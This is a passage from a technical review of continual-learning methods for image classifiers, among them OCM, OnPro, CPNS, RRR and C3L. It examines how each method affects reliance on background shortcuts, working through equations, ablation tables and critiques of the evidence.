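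Results with pretrained networks are somewhat more favourable. Adding DropTop to DualPrompt raised accuracy from 96.1% to 97.5% on the original ImageNet-9 photographs, from 90.8% to 93.5% on isolated objects and from 86.3% to 89.9% on repainted ones. DualPrompt's gains were larger where the usual cues were missing, as expected if DropTop reduced reliance on them. L2P gained about two points on all three versions. Neither experiment included random hiding as a comparison. On Split CIFAR-100, DropTop slightly lowered DualPrompt's average accuracy, from 83.2% to 82.7%.

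DropTop adds little computational overhead. It increased ER's training time on Split ImageNet-9 from 42.6 to 49.3 minutes, or about 16%, and needed 1% more graphics memory.

### Learning more than the current task needs

A learner can try to learn so many features that the shortcut is only one of them, instead of hiding the shortcut. *Online Continual Learning through Mutual Information Maximization* (Guo, Liu and Zhao, 2022) proposes OCM for this purpose. In the paper's example, all the dogs in the first task are black and all the cats are white, so the network can bring the classification loss to zero with two features, one for black and one for white. The next task contains chickens and pigs of many colours, so the network has to change its features and forgets the dogs and cats in the process. If it had learned shapes and textures in the first task, it would have had less to change.

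OCM therefore rewards the network for keeping as much information about the image as possible. The mutual information between an image $X$ and its features $F(X)$ measures how much the features reduce the uncertainty about which image it was:

$$I(X;F(X)) = H(X) - H(X \mid F(X)),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is hard to compute, so OCM maximises a lower bound. It makes an altered copy $x'_i$ of each image $x_i$ by cropping, flipping or removing colour, and trains the network to match each image with its own copy among the $B$ copies in the batch:

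$$I(X;F(X)) \;\ge\; \log B + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{g(x_i,x'_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} g(x_i,x'_j)}, \qquad g(x,x') = e^{F(x)^\top F(x')/r}.$$

The function $g$ is large when two images have similar features, and $r$ is a constant.

The running example shows why this discourages a network from learning the background alone. Suppose a batch has five airplanes in the sky and five cats on grass. A network that detects only sky or grass can narrow the match from ten copies to five, which brings the bound to $\log 10 - \log 5 = 0.69$. Matching every image correctly would bring it close to $\log 10 = 2.30$. This network can learn almost nothing more from the classification loss, but it can still learn from the matching task.

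The bound cannot exceed $\log B$, where $B$ is the batch size, so with batches of ten it can reach only $\log 10 = 2.30$. OCM enlarges the batch by rotating the left and right halves of each image separately and then rotating the whole image. This gives 16 versions of each image and raises the limit to $\log 160 = 5.08$.

However, matching images does not favour objects over backgrounds, because the shape of a cloud or the exact shade of blue also helps to identify a photograph. OCM may therefore learn both the wings and many details of the sky, and the output layer can still rely on the sky. The wing features would at least be available when a later task requires them.

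OCM also applies the classification loss only to stored images, whose classes are better balanced than those of the stream, and trains the current features to agree with those of a saved earlier network. It adds class labels to the matching objective to bring the features of same-class images closer together.

### Which parts of OCM help

On Split CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, OCM reached 77.2% accuracy. The best of the ten other methods that Guo and colleagues tested reached 64.1%, and ER reached 44.3%. All the methods trained in a single pass with one classifier over all classes. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed one part of OCM.

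| Change to OCM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| No agreement with the earlier network | 73.1% |
| No separate rotation of image halves | 70.7% |
| Classification loss on new images as well | 68.1% |
| Matching without class labels | 60.8% |
| No matching at all | 58.9% |
| No random cropping | 58.4% |

Guo and colleagues take the 58.9% as evidence that learning fuller features is very important. (They do not state the memory size for this figure, but it was presumably also 1,000.) The row above it weakens that conclusion. Matching images without class labels is the part that rewards the network for keeping information about each image, and on its own it added only about two points. The remaining 16 points came from using class labels to bring images of the same class together, and the network can use the sky for that if most of the airplane images share it. They did not test class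 labels without the image-by-image matching, so the matching's contribution to the full method is unknown.

Some of OCM's advantage also comes from the output layer. Applying the classification loss to new images as well as stored ones lowered performance by nine points, probably because the current classes then have more influence on the classifier. This is recency bias, which better features alone would not remove.

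The importance of cropping could have more to do with shortcuts. A random crop may remove most of the background or most of the object, so neither is always available. Removing colour from some images similarly makes blue a less reliable cue. But the ablation measured only ordinary accuracy, and cropping also helps networks generalise when there is no shortcut.

To measure how rich the features were, Guo and colleagues trained networks on 50 CIFAR-100 classes as a single task and computed the eigenvalues of the features, which show how strongly the features vary in different directions. OCM's features varied substantially in more directions than those of ER, SCR or DER++. OCM therefore seems to learn more features, though the measure does not distinguish features of objects from features of backgrounds.

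Adding the objective to other replay methods also helped. MIR's average over four datasets and several memory sizes rose from 37.5% to 46.3%, and DER++'s rose from 39.0% to 44.0%. These versions also included OCM's classification loss on stored images, so again the fuller features may not account for all of the gain.

### Class prototypes in OnPro

Wei and colleagues share the aim of learning fuller features but apply it to classes instead of single images. OnPro computes a prototype for each class in the current batch, which is the average of its features $z_j$:

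$$p_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j:\,y_j=i} z_j,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of images of class $i$ in the batch. OnPro computes a second prototype $\hat p_i$ from altered copies of the same images. It then pulls the two prototypes of each class together and pushes those of different classes apart, using the loss

$$\ell(P,\hat P) = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(p_i^\top \hat p_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(p_i^\top \hat p_j/\tau) + \sum_{j\ne i}\exp(p_i^\top p_j/\tau)}.$$

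OnPro scales the prototypes to length 1 and sets $\tau = 0.5$. It computes this loss separately on the new images and on the images from memory, then adds the two results. The loss on new images helps the network learn the current classes, and the loss on stored images keeps all the classes seen so far separate from one another.

Wei and colleagues argue that prototypes represent a class well and leave out information unrelated to it. Averaging removes details that vary between images, but the sky behind airplanes hardly varies, so it remains in the prototype.

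Suppose a network gives every picture with sky the same features and every picture with grass the opposite ones. On a batch of five airplanes in the sky and five cats on grass, the two prototypes point in opposite directions, and the loss is 0.036, the lowest possible value for two classes. If one of the airplanes is instead parked on grass, its features point opposite to those of the other four. This shortens the airplane average, but scaling it back to length 1 restores the same prototype. The loss therefore stays at 0.036, and the parked airplane does not push the network to change.

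Other losses in OnPro do respond to such exceptions. One pulls individual images of the same class together, which would draw the parked airplane towards the flying ones, and another is an ordinary classification loss on the stored images. The prototype loss can also help once the memory contains both airplanes and birds. Both prototypes reflect the sky, so the network needs another feature to separate them. The prototypes can therefore counter a local spurious feature, but they do little against a correlation that holds for most images of a class.

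The CIFAR-100 results give another reason to doubt that averaging is what helps. A replay batch of 64 images drawn from 100 classes covers about 47 of them, so a prototype is made from only 1.35 images on average, which leaves almost nothing to average. Even so, removing the prototype loss lowered accuracy from 22.7% to 19.3%.

### Extra practice on confused classes

OnPro also replays more images from classes that the network is likely to confuse. It considers two classes easy to confuse if their prototypes are close, and gives each pair of classes the probability

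$$P_{i,j} \propto \exp\!\big(-\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2\big).$$

If the squared distance is 0.5 between airplanes and birds and 2 between airplanes and cats, OnPro is about 4.5 times as likely to choose the first pair. On CIFAR-10, it picks 16 of the 64 replayed images this way and the other 48 at random. It combines the chosen images by mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions.

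This part of OnPro has the clearest mechanism for weakening a background shortcut. When a network relies on the sky, it places airplanes and birds close together, so OnPro often blends their images. The blended image shows a faint airplane and a faint bird against sky. Because both originals had sky, the background does not help the network predict the proportions of the two labels, so the network has to use the objects. The method is less useful for airplanes and cats, which such a network places far apart and OnPro therefore seldom blends.

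With 100 stored images on Split CIFAR-10, blending pairs chosen by distance gave 57.8% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for random pairs. The advantage shrank to 1.8 points with 500 stored images. This fits the idea that extra practice on confused classes helps most when the memory is small, but it doesn't show why the model confuses them.

### Where OnPro's advantage comes from

OnPro had the highest accuracy of the 14 methods that Wei and colleagues compared. On Split CIFAR-10 with 100 stored images, it scored 57.8%, against 47.5% for OCM and 19.4% for ER. Its lead over OCM fell to 5.9 points with 200 stored images and 2.5 with 500.

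OnPro's own ideas account for less than half of its difference from ER. The next table shows the results of removing them in turn, with 100 stored images for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 19.4% | 8.7% |
| OnPro without prototypes or extra sampling | 46.4% | 18.8% |
| OnPro with extra sampling only | 53.1% | 19.3% |
| OnPro with prototypes only | 52.0% | 21.5% |
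| Full OnPro | 57.8% | 22.7% |

The stripped-down version of OnPro keeps the rotated images taken from OCM, the classification loss on stored images, and the loss that pulls images of the same class together. It achieves 27.0 of the 38.4 points by which OnPro beats ER on CIFAR-10, and 10.1 of the 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The prototypes and the extra sampling add smaller gains.

It is unknown whether any of these gains come from weaker shortcuts. Wei and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary test images, where the sky still helps a model recognise an airplane. Their direct evidence about shortcuts is the heatmaps discussed earlier. Testing OnPro on isolated objects or swapped backgrounds would have been more informative.

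### Newer comparisons

By 2026, the gap between OnPro and plain replay had almost closed. *From Generic to Dedicated* (Wu, Wang and Lin, 2026) compared 11 online methods using several optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), including the standard SGD and AdamW. Its CIFAR-100 test matches one by Wei and colleagues in its main settings, with ten tasks, 2,000 stored images, and the same network type and batch sizes. The 2023 column below comes from Wei and colleagues, and the other three come from Wu and colleagues, who used 20 tasks and 5,000 stored images for Tiny-ImageNet.

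| Method | CIFAR-100, 2023 | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, AdamW | Tiny-ImageNet, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 10.7% | 27.94% | 33.07% | 23.90% |
| OCM | 34.4% | 33.21% | 37.45% | 25.68% |
| OnPro | 35.9% | 32.44% | 34.25% | 22.26% |
| CCL-DC (2024) | – | 38.80% | 43.99% | 28.35% |
| MOSE (2024) | – | 44.18% | 46.95% | 29.87% |

OnPro's score hardly changed between the two studies, but ER's tripled. With AdamW, OnPro led ER by only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and fell behind it on Tiny-ImageNet. The optimiser evidently contributed to ER's gain, since AdamW added five points, but the comparison does not show which other training details mattered. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues had also found plain replay hard to beat after careful tuning.

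ER reached 33% accuracy with no protection against shortcuts, which bears on the claim that shortcuts are the main obstacle in online learning. Its very low accuracy in 2023 had seemed to show how badly a replay learner fails without such protection. Either ordinary training choices had reduced ER's reliance on shortcuts, or shortcuts were never the main reason for its low score.

Wu and colleagues found that OnPro forgot less than ER with AdamW on CIFAR-100, with a relative forgetting of 21.9% compared with 36.2%. The two methods had almost equal final accuracies, so OnPro must have learned the new tasks less well to begin with. MOSE, the most accurate method, forgot slightly more than ER.

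A new optimiser with no component aimed at shortcuts also brought larger gains than OnPro's objectives did. Wu and colleagues' SPIN keeps a fast-changing and a slow-changing set of weights and computes gradients at a point between them. Replacing AdamW with SPIN's AdamW version raised ER on CIFAR-100 from 33.07% to 35.92% and MOSE from 46.95% to 48.33%.

*Online Versatile Incremental Learning* (2026) also compares against OCM and OnPro, on streams in which both classes and conditions can change. Neither set of methods includes DropTop, so the results don't show how it compares with newer methods.

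Pretraining makes a far bigger difference than any of these methods. In *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026), two prompt-based methods reached 80.5% and 86.9% at the end of an online CIFAR-100 stream with separate classes in each task. Guo and colleagues noted in 2022 that pretraining on many classes is another way to get fuller features. With pretraining, most of the feature learning happens before the stream begins.

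### When different features are not better features

Some class-incremental methods add a new network for each task, freeze the old ones, and feed the features of all the networks to a single classifier. One example is DER (dynamically expandable representation), which is unrelated to the replay method also called DER. These methods often encourage each new network to learn features that differ from the old ones, so that the networks complement each other.

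Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, argue that rewarding a new network for learning different features can make shortcuts worse. Suppose the first network learned to detect wings on airplanes. When birds arrive, the details of their wings would help distinguish them from airplanes. But wing features resemble what the first network already provides, so the reward steers the new network towards something else, such as the branches on which many birds sit.

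They express this with a training objective $L_{\text{sup}} + \beta D$, where $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the classification loss, $D$ is a penalty for resembling the old features and $\beta$ is its weight. Let $C_s$ be features that capture the shared details, such as wings, and $C_d$ features that rely on a different cue. Training prefers the different cue when

$$L_{\text{sup}}(C_d) - L_{\text{sup}}(C_s) < \beta\,\big[D(C_s) - D(C_d)\big].$$

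If using the wings would lower the classification loss by 0.05 but raise the penalty by 0.2, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the weighted penalty rises by 0.1, and the total loss is lower when the network ignores the wings.

The inequality describes when the problem would occur but does not show that it does. The penalty $D$ is also a simplification, since DER encourages different features through an extra classifier. The pressure to be different can also work in the opposite direction. If the first network had learned only the sky, this pressure would push the second one away from the sky and perhaps towards wings.

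### Counterfactual features

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CPNS, tests whether the network's features are both sufficient and necessary for the right answer. A feature vector is sufficient if it leads the network to the correct class, and necessary if altering it slightly makes the network no longer choose that class.

To make the altered vector, CPNS finds the competing class whose stored feature vectors lie closest. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ that moves the original vector $\hat c$ towards that class, by reducing

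$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \text{softplus}^2\big[r(\hat c + \delta) - \tau\big],$$

where $r$ is the distance to the second-nearest vector of the competing class, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\text{softplus}(u) = \log(1+e^u)$. The first term keeps the change small, and the second brings the vector close to real examples of the other class.

If $m$ is the margin by which the correct class beats its strongest rival, the loss for the original vector $v$ and the altered vector $\bar v$ is

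$$\frac{\text{softplus}(-m(v)) + \text{softplus}(m(\bar v))}{\log 2}.$$

The loss is low when the network classifies the original correctly and gives a different answer for the altered version. CPNS applies this loss both within the current task (intra-task) and between old and new classes (inter-task). The inter-task part alters only the new network's features, which tests whether the new network helps tell old and new classes apart.

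The second half of the loss keeps training the network after the classification loss has become small, so it could help overcome gradient starvation. But it does not rule out shortcuts. If the features encode only the background, moving an airplane's features towards those of cats amounts to replacing sky with grass, which changes the prediction to "cat" and satisfies the loss. Experiments are needed to determine whether CPNS reduces shortcuts.

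### A direct test with swapped backgrounds

Zhang and colleagues ran the kind of test that OnPro lacks. They used CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, with 100 species in the first task and 20 in each later one. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto pictures of forest, grassland or water. They assigned each species one type of background, which appeared in 90% of its training images. At test time, they placed the same birds on all three types.

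| Method | Assigned background | Other backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 57.50% | 48.63% | 8.87 points |
| DER with CPNS | 59.22% | 53.49% | 5.73 points |
| BitFea | 58.41% | 51.54% | 6.87 points |
| BitFea with CPNS | 60.12% | 55.52% | 4.60 points |
| CPrompt (pretrained) | 81.92% | 78.93% | 2.99 points |
| CPrompt with intra-task CPNS | 82.80% | 81.17% | 1.63 points |

Both test conditions use pasted birds, so an unfamiliar look cannot explain the drop. CPNS helped much more on the other backgrounds than on the assigned ones, which is good evidence that the networks depended less on the background. For DER, CPNS removed about a third of the drop. On the other backgrounds, the share of old birds that the network mistook for birds from the newest task also fell, from 18.5% to 15.1%.

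A second test hid parts of the birds. When it hid the part that mattered most to the prediction, DER dropped by 12.4 points without CPNS and 9.1 with it. The smaller drop suggests that the network used more of the bird with CPNS.

On ordinary benchmarks, the gains were modest. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, final accuracy rose from 64.35% to 66.53% for DER and from 69.53% to 70.78% for BitFea. On CUB-200 with its original photographs, DER's gain was larger (52.88% to 56.86%) and BitFea's was smaller (55.73% to 56.44%).

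These results come from a setting where good features are much easier to learn than in a single pass. DER and BitFea trained for 200 epochs on the first task and 170 on each later one, with 2,000 stored images. The background was also a weaker cue than in the running example, because about a third of the species in every task shared each type of background. With only two classes in a task, as in the running example, a network could classify almost every image by its background.

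CPNS would be hard to use on an online stream because it depends on timing. For the first 100 epochs of each task, it uses only the intra-task part, so the network learns the current classes before comparing them with old ones. When Zhang and colleagues started both parts together, DER's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.16%, compared with 75.36% without CPNS. With the delay, it was 77.08%. The intra-task part alone gave 76.31%, so it may be the more practical choice for a single pass.

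Freezing would then be riskier. In a stream, the airplane-and-cat network would see each image only once before DER froze it. If that network had learned to detect little besides sky and grass, replaying old airplanes could change how the classifier used its features but could no longer improve them.

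## Does telling the model where to look help?

Unlike the methods described so far, another group gives the network information about where the object is in a picture. The earliest of these stores a map with each image in the memory, marking the pixels behind the network's prediction, and trains later versions of the network to rely on the same pixels. A newer one, C3L, makes the map with outside models, because if the network relied on the sky when the image was stored, its own map would mark the sky.

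### Storing an explanation with each image

Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, suggest that networks forget partly because they stop using the evidence behind their earlier decisions. Their method, RRR, computes a heatmap for each stored image at the end of a task, usually with Grad-CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM++. Later training adds a penalty for any change in the map,

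$$L_{\text{RRR}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat s)}\,\lVert s_\theta(x) - \hat s\rVert_1,$$

where $\hat s$ is the saved map, $s_\theta(x)$ is the current one, and the norm adds up the absolute differences over all positions. The maps take little space. For an image of 224×224 pixels, Grad-CAM gave a 7×7 map of 196 bytes.

The table shows accuracy at the end of class-incremental training over many epochs, with one classifier for all classes. The CUB-200 bird test began with 100 species and then added ten per task, with only five images of each.

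| Benchmark | ER | ER with RRR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | 50.1% | 55.1% |
| Birds, 11 tasks | 19.8% | 23.6% |

RRR is also meant to prevent explanation drift, in which a network keeps giving the right answer but for different reasons. To measure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked whether the peak of the heatmap fell on the bird. With plain ER, it did so for 80.0% of correct answers just after each task and for 68.9% at the end. With RRR, the figures were slightly higher, at 82.1% and 70.3%, but the drift was no smaller.

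RRR has shown no benefit over plain replay in single-pass training. *Saliency Guided Experience Packing for Replay in Continual Learning* (Saha and Roy, 2021) compared online methods on CUB-200, using a pretrained network and a separate output for each task. With one stored image per class, RRR scored 62.9% and plain replay 65.0%. With two, the scores were 67.1% and 68.3%.

Their own method, EPR, uses the heatmap to save space. It stores only the most relevant patch of each image and replays it on a black background. Because patches are small, the memory can hold more of them than whole images. With the space of one image per class, EPR scored 72.1%, while patches cut out at random scored 67.4%, so the heatmaps helped choose useful patches.

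### How a saved map can preserve a shortcut

In October 2026, Elisha and colleagues objected that RRR and EPR take their targets from the network they are supposed to correct. If the network already relies on the background when it saves a map, later training will keep it relying on the background. They call this a self-referential drift loop.

Suppose after the first task, the network bases its answer for a stored airplane 80% on the sky and 20% on the airplane itself. RRR saves these proportions. When birds arrive, the sky no longer separates the stored classes, so replay pushes the network to rely more on the airplane itself. If the split moves to 50% each, both proportions change by 0.3 and the penalty is 0.6, while keeping the old split has no penalty. RRR therefore works against the correction that replay would otherwise make.

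The saved map preserves the shortcut, and Elisha and colleagues argue that the loop also reinforces it across tasks. This could happen if a network that must keep using the sky to recognize airplanes from an earlier task also uses it to recognize birds in a new one, because RRR would then save the birds' maps as further targets. A single pass might worsen this, since the maps would come from a network that has had little time to learn anything beyond the easiest cue.

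EPR could do more damage than RRR. If a network relies on the sky to recognize airplanes, EPR would store a patch of sky and discard the airplane. EPR gives priority to patches that the network still classifies correctly on their own, but that wouldn't prevent the problem, because this network would classify the patch of sky as an airplane.

The argument is sound, but the evidence that the loop does harm in practice is indirect. Elisha and colleagues tested RRR on biased data without comparing it with plain ER, so the results cannot show that saving maps made the bias worse. On ordinary bird photographs, most saved maps are probably good, since the map's peak was on the bird for 80% of correct answers just after each task.

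### Marking the parts of the object

Elisha and colleagues' alternative is C3L, short for Concept-Consistent Continual Learning. It gets its targets in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, lists visual features of each class. For airplanes, these might be wings, a tail fin and engines.
2. SAM 3, a segmentation model that searches an image for whatever a text prompt describes, marks the pixels of each feature in every stored image.
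3. C3L merges the marked regions into one mask $C$, which is 1 on the listed features and 0 elsewhere.

An optional filter drops features that SAM 3 finds in fewer than 15% of a class's images. It made little difference, raising accuracy on CUB-200 from 82.5% to 83.7%.

During later tasks, C3L computes a relevance map $S$ for each replayed image and compares it with the mask. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_c\, L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_s\, L_{\text{stab}}, \qquad L_{\text{concept}} = \text{BCE}(S \odot C,\; C),$$

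where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss on new and stored images, BCE is binary cross-entropy, and C3L rescales $S$ to run from 0 to 1. A pixel inside the mask adds $-\log S$ to the sum behind the concept loss, which is 1.6 at a relevance of 0.2 and 0.1 at a relevance of 0.9. Pixels outside the mask add nothing.

The mask does not depend on the network's state, so a network's reliance on the sky cannot make the sky part of the target. But the concept loss does not penalise relevance on the sky. A map with values of 0.9 on both the wings and the sky would satisfy it almost perfectly, so C3L needs another mechanism to reduce the background's influence.

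### Why the background should lose relevance

That reason comes from the way C3L computes the map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the correct class and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. The total stays roughly constant on the way, so the relevance of all pixels adds up to approximately the score $f$:

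$$\sum_{\text{object parts}} S + \sum_{\text{background}} S \approx f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_{\text{background}} S \approx f\,(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of relevance on the marked parts and $S$ is the map before rescaling. If the score is 10 and $\rho$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, background relevance falls from 5 to 3. Elisha and colleagues call this crowding out.

They present it as a hypothesis. It isn't guaranteed to hold, because conservation is only approximate, some relevance values are negative, and the concept loss uses the rescaled map. The score can also grow. If it rose from 10 to 17 in the example, background relevance would be 5.1, slightly more than before.

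To test the hypothesis, they trained a vision transformer on CUB-200 and tracked the first task's test images through the remaining nine tasks. The share of relevance on the marked parts rose from 52% to 72%, while the background's share fell from 46% to 28%. The two shares together stayed between 98% and 100% of the score.

This shows that the change in relevance carries over to images outside the memory and lasts while the network learns 180 more species. It is weaker evidence for crowding out, because the shares add up to about 100%, so when one rises the others must fall, whatever the cause. The measurement also divides relevance by the score, so the background's share could have fallen because the score grew, even if the background's contribution stayed the same. A direct check would be to replace the backgrounds and count how many answers change.

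### A second term for the background

Relevance that leaves the sky might move to some new cue in the background. To prevent this, C3L also saves the network's own relevance map $S^{\text{ref}}$ when an image enters the memory. With $B = 1 - C$ marking the background, the stability term is

$$L_{\text{stab}} = 1 - \cos\big(S \odot B,\; S^{\text{ref}} \odot B\big).$$

The cosine compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall strength.

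This seems to reintroduce the loop, because the target again comes from the network. Elisha and colleagues reply that the term fixes the location of the background relevance but not its amount. Crowding out can therefore still reduce that amount.

The reply is only partly right. Suppose the saved background map has a relevance of 0.8 on the sky and 0.1 on the runway. Halving both values leaves the cosine at 1 and the loss at 0, as they argue. But if the network learns to ignore the sky and keeps using the runway as before, the cosine drops to 0.12 and the loss rises to 0.88. The term therefore penalizes removing a single bad cue, even though it allows relevance to fall evenly across the background. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that C3L weakens background cues already present in the saved map but does not fully remove them.

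*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026), by the same researchers, penalises background relevance directly, but outside continual learning. C3L doesn't, because the language model may miss a useful part of the object, which would then count as background, and because some context helps recognition. The only test of direct suppression in C3L also removed replay, so it doesn't show which treatment of the background is better.

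### Results on biased data

Elisha and colleagues compared C3L with other methods on two biased datasets. FITZ contains 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. About 47% of the photographs show the two lightest of six skin types, and about 13% show the two darkest. I-100C is Split ImageNet-100C, the noise benchmark from the experiments on bias transfer. BGS uses attribute labels to balance the memory, and BiasPruner is a debiasing method for medical images. The last row gives the overlap between heatmaps and annotated outlines of the birds in CUB-200. All the networks were pretrained.

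| Measure | RRR | EPR | BGS | BiasPruner | C3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, FITZ | 38.7% | 40.6% | 56.9% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy, I-100C | 31.5% | 33.0% | 51.4% | 48.5% | 64.2% |
| Overlap with birds | 52.6% | 53.8% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 58.8% |

C3L did best on every measure, but the first two rows are weak evidence about shortcuts. They give overall accuracy, not the gap between skin types or the share of answers that change when noise is added, and a method can have higher overall accuracy simply because it forgets less.

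The cues in these datasets also do not fit C3L's mechanism, because moving relevance from the background to the object would not remove them. The noise in I-100C covers the whole image, including the parts that SAM 3 marks, and skin tone is visible in and around the affected area. Pretraining further complicates the I-100C result, because the network had already trained on ImageNet, the source of the benchmark's classes.

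Elisha and colleagues point out that the overlap with birds partly follows from the training objective, since C3L trains the network to place relevance on parts of the bird. But they used LRP for training and Grad-CAM for evaluation, so the improvement isn't specific to one kind of map. The maximum score is also low because the measure marks the most relevant half of each image. For a bird that fills 30% of the picture, even a perfect map would reach only 60%.

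A test outside continual learning is more relevant to backgrounds. Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on 2,500 ImageNet photographs and tested it on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual poses and settings. Accuracy rose from 21.9% to 36.9% with C3L but was 21.6% with RRR. The gain is consistent with C3L making the network less dependent on the usual backgrounds, though ObjectNet also changes the objects' poses.

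### Which parts of C3L help

The next table shows accuracy for a pretrained vision transformer with 1,000 stored images. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Version | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Full C3L | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| Saved maps as targets for parts and background | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Without the stability term | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| Without the concept term | 77.1% | 73.7% |
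| Without either (ER) | 72.3% | 70.9% |

The second row comes closest to testing the loop. This version keeps the division into parts and background but trains the network to match its own saved maps in both. Its score was 2.4 points lower on one dataset and 3.5 lower on the other. It also changes the formula for the background, so the source of the targets may not explain the whole difference. It still did far better than ER, which suggests that saved maps help more than they harm on ordinary images.

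Marking separate parts worked better than marking the whole object. When Elisha and colleagues gave SAM 3 only the class name, average accuracy across all stages on ImageNet-R fell from 83.9% to 81.1%. The choice of explanation method mattered less. Giving RRR the same kind of relevance map as C3L raised its accuracy on CUB-200 from 76.9% to 78.1%, still well below C3L's 83.7%.

C3L works without its two outside models or pretraining. Elisha and colleagues trained a network from scratch on ten tasks from PartImageNet, a dataset in which people have marked the parts of each object. C3L scored 59.1% with its automatic masks and 58.8% with the human ones, compared with 52.7% for EPR, 51.3% for RRR and 44.2% for ER.

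The PartImageNet result shows that the masks contain useful information no matter who draws them, but the comparison is still uneven because the other methods had no masks. When Elisha and colleagues applied the concept loss to new images as well as stored ones, a convolutional network reached 83.9% on CUB-200, slightly more than the 83.0% from ordinary training on all the data together. Some of C3L's advantage must therefore come from the extra supervision rather than from better protection of old knowledge.

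### Errors in the masks and cues inside the object

The outside models can make mistakes. GPT-4o-mini sometimes lists features that nobody could outline, such as "graceful posture", and SAM 3 often misses parts that cover less than 2% of the image. C3L tolerates some of these mistakes. Grounded SAM found only 59% of a set of detailed bird features, compared with 86% for SAM 3, but when Elisha and colleagues replaced SAM 3 with it, C3L's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell only from 82.7% to 82.0%.

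Errors that follow the shortcut would be more harmful. If a segmentation model had also learned to associate airplanes with the sky, it might fail to mark the wings of parked ones, and C3L would then give no guidance on the images where it is most needed. The test with Grounded SAM measured how often features were missed overall, but not whether misses depended on the background.

A mask also doesn't specify how the network should use the region. A language model could well list legs among the features of a dog, and C3L would then reward the network for relying on them, even though legs are Kim and colleagues' example of a shortcut. The same could happen with colour if all the cars in a task are red.

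### Outside guidance in a single pass

Elisha and colleagues trained C3L for 20 epochs on most datasets and 50 on CUB-200, and they left online learning to future work. Generating the masks would not be the main obstacle to online use, because SAM 3 would need to process only the images that enter the memory. With reservoir sampling and 500 slots, that is about 2,800 of the 50,000 images in Split CIFAR-10. But at 32×32 pixels, 2% of an image is about 20 pixels, so many parts might be too small to find. C3L also has to compute a relevance map for every replayed image at every step.

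Timing is a greater problem. C3L applies its extra losses only to images from earlier tasks, so nothing stops the network from learning to rely on the sky during the first task. Correction starts only when training on birds begins, and because training makes a single pass through the data, it is limited to the steps of the later tasks. Applying the concept loss to new images would start the correction immediately, but SAM 3 would then have to process every image in the stream.

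One method with outside guidance has faced a planted shortcut in a single pass. Bellitto, Proietto Salanitri and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Attention-based Modulation for Continual Learning*, train a second network to predict where people would look in each picture. Its features multiply those of the classifier at several layers:

$$z_i = \sigma\big(W_i\,(z_{i-1} \odot g_{i-1})\big),$$

where $z$ are the classifier's features, $g$ are those of the gaze network, $W_i$ are the classifier's weights and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The classification loss does not change the gaze network, so a shortcut in the class labels cannot directly alter its features. Predicting gaze is also the same problem in every task, and the gaze network got slightly better at it over the stream, while the classifier's Grad-CAM maps deteriorated.

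For the shortcut test, Bellitto and colleagues split ten ImageNet classes into five tasks and brightened the training images by a different amount for each class, but left the test images unchanged. With one classifier over all classes, the replay method ER-ACE scored 50.1% after training on normal images and 28.5% after training on the brightened ones. Adding the gaze network raised the 28.5% to 44.1%, recovering about 72% of the drop.

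Part of that gain is probably unrelated to the shortcut, because the gaze network also raised ER-ACE from 24.9% to 33.1% on an ordinary stream of 100 classes with 2,000 stored images. Directing attention to the right place cannot explain the rest, because the added brightness covers the object as well as the background. The gaze network had trained beforehand on other ImageNet pictures, in which brightness did not reveal the class, so its features may respond less to brightness. A planted background would more directly test whether knowing where the object is helps, but neither C3L nor the gaze method has been tested on one in a single pass.
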